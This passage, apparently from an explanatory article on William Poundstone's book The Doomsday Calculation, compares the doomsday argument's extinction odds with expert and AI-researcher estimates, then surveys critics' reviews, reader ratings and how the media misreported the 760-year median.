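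The physicist Raphael Bousso made the first of these points in a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He accepts that we are probably typical among intelligent beings and infers that humanity will probably die out within a million years, but says we can't tell from this whether AI will be the cause. He does think the same reasoning rules out one popular scenario, the replacement of humans by a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of machines, because we would then be among the first intelligent beings on Earth. Under Gott's rule, there is only about one chance in 1,000 that machine minds will eventually outnumber all the humans born so far by at least 1,000 to 1.

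That conclusion depends on counting machines in our reference class. If the class contains only humans, the argument puts no limit on how many machines come after us or how long they last. The class could also end without a catastrophe. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* mentions several ways in which human births could stop harmlessly: people might upload their minds to computers, leave the world to AI successors they consider worthy, or give way to a genetically engineered species. Poundstone seems to allow for this in the closing pages, just after his remark about earning a long future. He sees in the distance "a singularity, a boundary of the reference class", and calls it the end of the world "as we know it", restoring the words he had cut when quoting Ulam.

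### How the risk compares with other estimates

The doomsday argument implies a total risk for any given period, which we can compare with estimates based on particular threats. About 118 billion people have been born so far, and at 132 million births a year, about 9.8 billion more will be born by 2100. Under the argument, the chance that births stop before then is 9.8/(118 + 9.8), or about 8%. The table uses the same inputs for other periods.

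| Source of estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | End of human births, from any cause | Next 10 years | 1.1% |
| Doomsday argument | End of human births, from any cause | By 2100 | 8% |
| Doomsday argument | End of human births, from any cause | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction, from any cause | By 2100 | 6% |
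| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, from AI | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Bostrom, as Poundstone reports | Failure to survive in the long term | No fixed date | About 25% |

The 6% comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity. According to the LessWrong essay, the experts knew of the doomsday argument and it influenced them to some extent, so their forecast is not fully independent support for the 8%. The forecast is also dated, since the experts made it before the recent advances in AI.

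The 2023 survey covers only AI, and its outcome includes people surviving but permanently losing control of their future, as well as extinction. Its mean is almost three times its median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Individual estimates differ even more. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below 0.01% in 2024. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That is at least nine times the chance of extinction from all causes that the doomsday argument gives for the same decade.

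The doomsday argument's estimate of the risk this century is no more pessimistic than those of many people who study the dangers directly. Over longer periods it is far more pessimistic, giving humanity less than one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million years at the present birth rate. Bostrom's estimate of a three in four chance of long-term survival reflects the view that a species that gets through its most dangerous period could be safe for a very long time.

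## How was the book reviewed and reported?

Most reviewers enjoyed the book, but few wrote that the doomsday argument had convinced them. The American trade magazine Kirkus Reviews called it "an amusing, entertaining effort to answer the unanswerable". Its reviewer liked Poundstone's enthusiasm and the book's many counterintuitive results, and thought attentive readers would be rewarded. The reviewer compared the book to the work of Malcolm Gladwell, a journalist who writes bestsellers about social science, and said both writers make an implausible statement and then produce evidence that it is true, "maybe".

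Kirkus's one reservation, an odd one for a book on probability, is that there is "perhaps less than meets the eye" because the results are always probabilities. The reviewer retells the mammogram problem, which is a good example of a probability worth knowing, but the answer in the review is wrong. A woman who tests positive has about a 1 in 12 chance of having cancer, but the review gives "about 1 in 9". Even if the test caught every cancer, the chance would be only 1 in 11, because about ten of the 99 healthy women in every 100 would also test positive. It is unclear from the review whether the error is Kirkus's or Poundstone's.

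Publishers Weekly's *Books by William Poundstone and Complete Book Reviews* calls *The Doomsday Calculation* "intriguing, if less than revelatory". The magazine was warmer about his earlier book on outguessing other people, which it called "intriguing and immensely useful".

A newspaper review from about September 2019 was warmer. RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* reprints its opening without naming the newspaper or the reviewer. The reviewer wonders whether doomsday arguments are only a "geeks' parlor game" but notes that some of their supporters are "no puny intellects". The reviewer also admires the "vivid and subtle ease" with which Poundstone handles the arguments for and against, making each side persuasive in turn. Poundstone is not neutral, though; according to Leon, he goes through twelve of the most common refutations and explains why he thinks they fail.

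Leon reviewed the British edition, calling it a "fun and energetic romp" that lacks a little focus and structure. The blurb suggested a survey of the many uses of Bayes' theorem, but Poundstone soon settles on the question of how long humanity will last. Leon expected that readers interested in the theorem, or in the threats to our survival, would want more on those subjects. Leon praised the concise explanations of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, but found the account of the multiverse too brief. Poundstone's mention that space can expand faster than light is so casual that a reader might miss how strange the idea is.

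The reviewer for Timeteam, a blog that covered the British edition in August 2019, was less impressed, finding the substance thin and the thought experiments tiresome by the end. The reviewer thought Wikipedia explained Gott's ideas more clearly, but liked the claim that a company's age is the best guide to how much longer it will last. In support, the reviewer noted that Warren Buffett's ten best investments were in companies between 42 and 234 years old, with only two under a century old. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the ten companies were picked for their success.

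None of these reviews is signed by a statistician or philosopher, and none works through the choice between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, on which the doomsday argument depends. Mark Greenberg gave John Leslie's earlier book on the subject a more searching review in the London Review of Books. *Apocalypse not just now* challenges the argument's central premise by objecting to the urn comparison.

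### Readers' ratings and complaints

On Goodreads, 357 people have rated *The Doomsday Calculation*, giving it an average of 3.64 stars out of five. The aggregator Margins reports a separate set of 54 Goodreads ratings for *How to Predict Everything*, which average 3.19.

| Rating | *The Doomsday Calculation* | *How to Predict Everything* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 65 (18%) | 11% |
| 4 stars | 143 (40%) | 26% |
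| 3 stars | 111 (31%) | 39% |
| 2 stars | 31 (9%) | 19% |
| 1 star | 7 (2%) | 6% |

The gap between the averages is about three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. The British title, *How to Predict Everything*, may have contributed by leading readers to expect too much. But the people who rated the two editions may also have differed in other ways.

Readers most often praise the book's clear explanations. One who had read three of Poundstone's earlier books thinks he works well because he builds each book around one or two simple ideas and rarely picks one he doesn't understand. Another, a mathematician, accepts that a popular book can't show much of the mathematics but would have liked an appendix.

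The most specific complaint is about how Poundstone states the puzzles. One reader, who otherwise finds his writing clear, says he states Sleeping Beauty and two similar problems badly, adding irrelevant details or omitting necessary ones, so that you have to look them up online to see what he is asking. A second reader agrees. Stating the puzzles precisely matters more here than in most popular science because small details determine the answers, as in Olum's case of the numbered rooms.

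Several readers found the second half convoluted, or thought it covered too many subjects too thinly and didn't link them well enough to the first half. Others preferred the second half, and one found the first half harder. A StoryGraph reader who took a couple of months to finish the book called it very dense but not particularly hard to understand. Some of the book has also dated. Two Goodreads reviewers in 2023 disliked how often Elon Musk appears and how seriously Poundstone takes him.

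The early reviews on NetGalley, a service that gives readers advance copies, are mostly favourable. The reviewer who wrote the longest one calls the book "totally enjoyable" but gets Poundstone's name wrong five times, calling him "Gladstone". The reviewer also says Poundstone found no theories anyone could call optimistic. That can't be right, since Poundstone reports Bostrom's fairly hopeful view of humanity's long-term prospects.

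### Is the fault in the book or in the argument?

Poundstone is responsible for a badly stated puzzle and a crowded second half, but other complaints would apply to any book on the subject. The Antick Musings review, *The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone*, calls him "a born explainer" and the book fun to read, but the reviewer doesn't "buy a whole lot of it". The reviewer compares the thought experiments to the physicist's proverbial spherical cow, a simplification so drastic that the result may not apply to real cows. Anyone who rejects the starting assumptions can also reject the conclusion.

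The same review excuses Poundstone because he is only explaining what people in the field think. That is fair for the chapters on AI, where he reports other people's fears, but too generous for the doomsday argument, where he defends Gott's version as free of error. Objections to Gott's method therefore also apply to the book.

A StoryGraph reviewer clearly explains one of these objections, that Gott's rule is only for cases where you know nothing better. The reviewer learned the rule as a computer science student, as a trick for writing operating systems. A computer shares its processor among many programs, and it can do this more efficiently if it can predict how long each one will need. A program that has run for a quarter of a second will, on average, need about another quarter of a second. But an hour after sunrise, the same rule predicts that sunset is an hour away, while anyone who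 knows how long a day lasts would say about eleven hours. The reviewer thinks that what palaeontologists know about the lifespans of species should likewise replace the rule for predicting human extinction.

This is essentially Caves's objection to Gott. The reviewer adds that a typical species may last around three million years, but that this average could mislead us too, because we are living through a mass extinction. Gott had compared his range with the record of other species and found that they agreed, so the fossil record doesn't refute his range in calendar time. It is a bigger problem for Poundstone's 760 years, which is far shorter than the remaining lifespan one would expect for a typical species.

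In his Vox article, Poundstone quotes a much harsher critic, the physicist Eric J. Lerner, who called the doomsday argument "pseudo-science, a mere manipulation of numbers". Poundstone says he first reacted in much the same way because he thought a prediction had to rest on data. The argument does use data, but only on births, not causes. Timeteam's reviewer was unsure whether ignoring causes is a strength or a weakness, and suggested that complex events may be too unpredictable for a causal forecast to do better.

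One Goodreads reviewer objects on political grounds, calling the book "laundered longtermism". Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to the effects of our actions on the far future, partly because so many people could live then. The label doesn't fit the book's main argument very well. If the doomsday argument is right, an enormous future population is very unlikely, which weakens one of the main reasons for longtermism.

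### How a median became a forecast

Poundstone promoted the book in the summer of 2019 with articles and interviews, and some of the headlines were bolder than what he wrote. His essay in *The Wall Street Journal* appeared on 27 June under the headline "'Doomsday' Math Says Humanity May Have Just 760 Years Left", as quoted in *Has a Computer Pinpointed When the World Will End?*, an article from the Christian ministry Amazing Facts. The line above his Vox article read "760 years, give or take", which suggests a much smaller margin of error than the calculation has. In the article, Poundstone writes of "even odds" and says that the argument gives the date only "very, very approximately".

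Poundstone also appeared on two podcasts. The *Skeptic* magazine podcast of 23 July advertised answers to questions such as how Buffett keeps beating the stock market and how much longer your romance will last, then added that the answers would be "at least considered". The magazine's publisher, Michael Shermer, had endorsed the book as "a gripping read". The American publisher also quotes Gott, who called it "definitive", but his praise carries little weight as an independent verdict because the book defends his method. The introduction to the other podcast, Science Focus' *Can we really predict when doomsday will happen?*, describes a formula that can "pinpoint the end of something with a reasonable amount of certainty". Gott's rule can't be both that precise and that certain, since at 95% confidence the upper limit of its range for the remaining time is 1,521 times the lower limit.

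BroBible left out the uncertainty in its headline, "Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct In The Next 760 Years". The article itself quotes Poundstone saying that there is a 50% chance of extinction within about 760 years and a 50% chance that we survive longer, "possibly long past that". In the book, Poundstone describes the number as "a median birth-clock Copernican prediction translated into years". Moguldom, a business news site, kept the uncertainty by reporting a 50% chance.

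Amazing Facts made a different mistake. It called 760 years the "outer limit" for the next 100 billion births and counted from 1993, the year of Gott's paper in *Nature*, although Poundstone's calculation starts from the present. It then recommended biblical prophecy as a better guide to the future.

The British publisher's description of the book makes the same error as BroBible's headline. It says the calculation "predicts that the human species will become extinct in 760 years", and adds that some people think we might have only twenty. Twenty years matches the bottom of the 95% range on Poundstone's inputs. The newspaper review on RealClearBooks likewise mentions estimates of our demise "in as little as 12 years", the bottom of a similar range with different inputs. A later headline in Scientific American used the upper limit of about 17,000 years. These figures are mostly different points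 on much the same distribution, rather than rival forecasts.

| Where the figure appeared | Figure | What it is | Chance that humanity lasts longer, under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClearBooks | 12 years | Bottom of a 95% range | 97.5% |
| British publisher | 20 years | Bottom of a 95% range | 97.5% |
| BroBible | 760 years | Median | 50% |
| Timeteam | 9,120 years | Upper limit with 95% certainty | 5% |
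| Scientific American | 17,000 years | Upper limit with 95% certainty | 5% |

Timeteam was the most careful of the five, because its reviewer gave a 95% chance of extinction within 9,120 years. That limit is based on 60 billion past births and 125 million a year from now on. It is lower than Scientific American's mainly because it assumes fewer past births.

News coverage also shaped opinions of the book among people who hadn't read it. In May 2020, a Goodreads user who had seen only an article in *The New Zealand Herald* wrote a long review calling the book useless because a 50% prediction "is right either way". No single outcome could refute the median, but the forecast still has content because it assigns a probability to every possible length of time, and anyone who expects humanity to last for many thousands of years disagrees with it.
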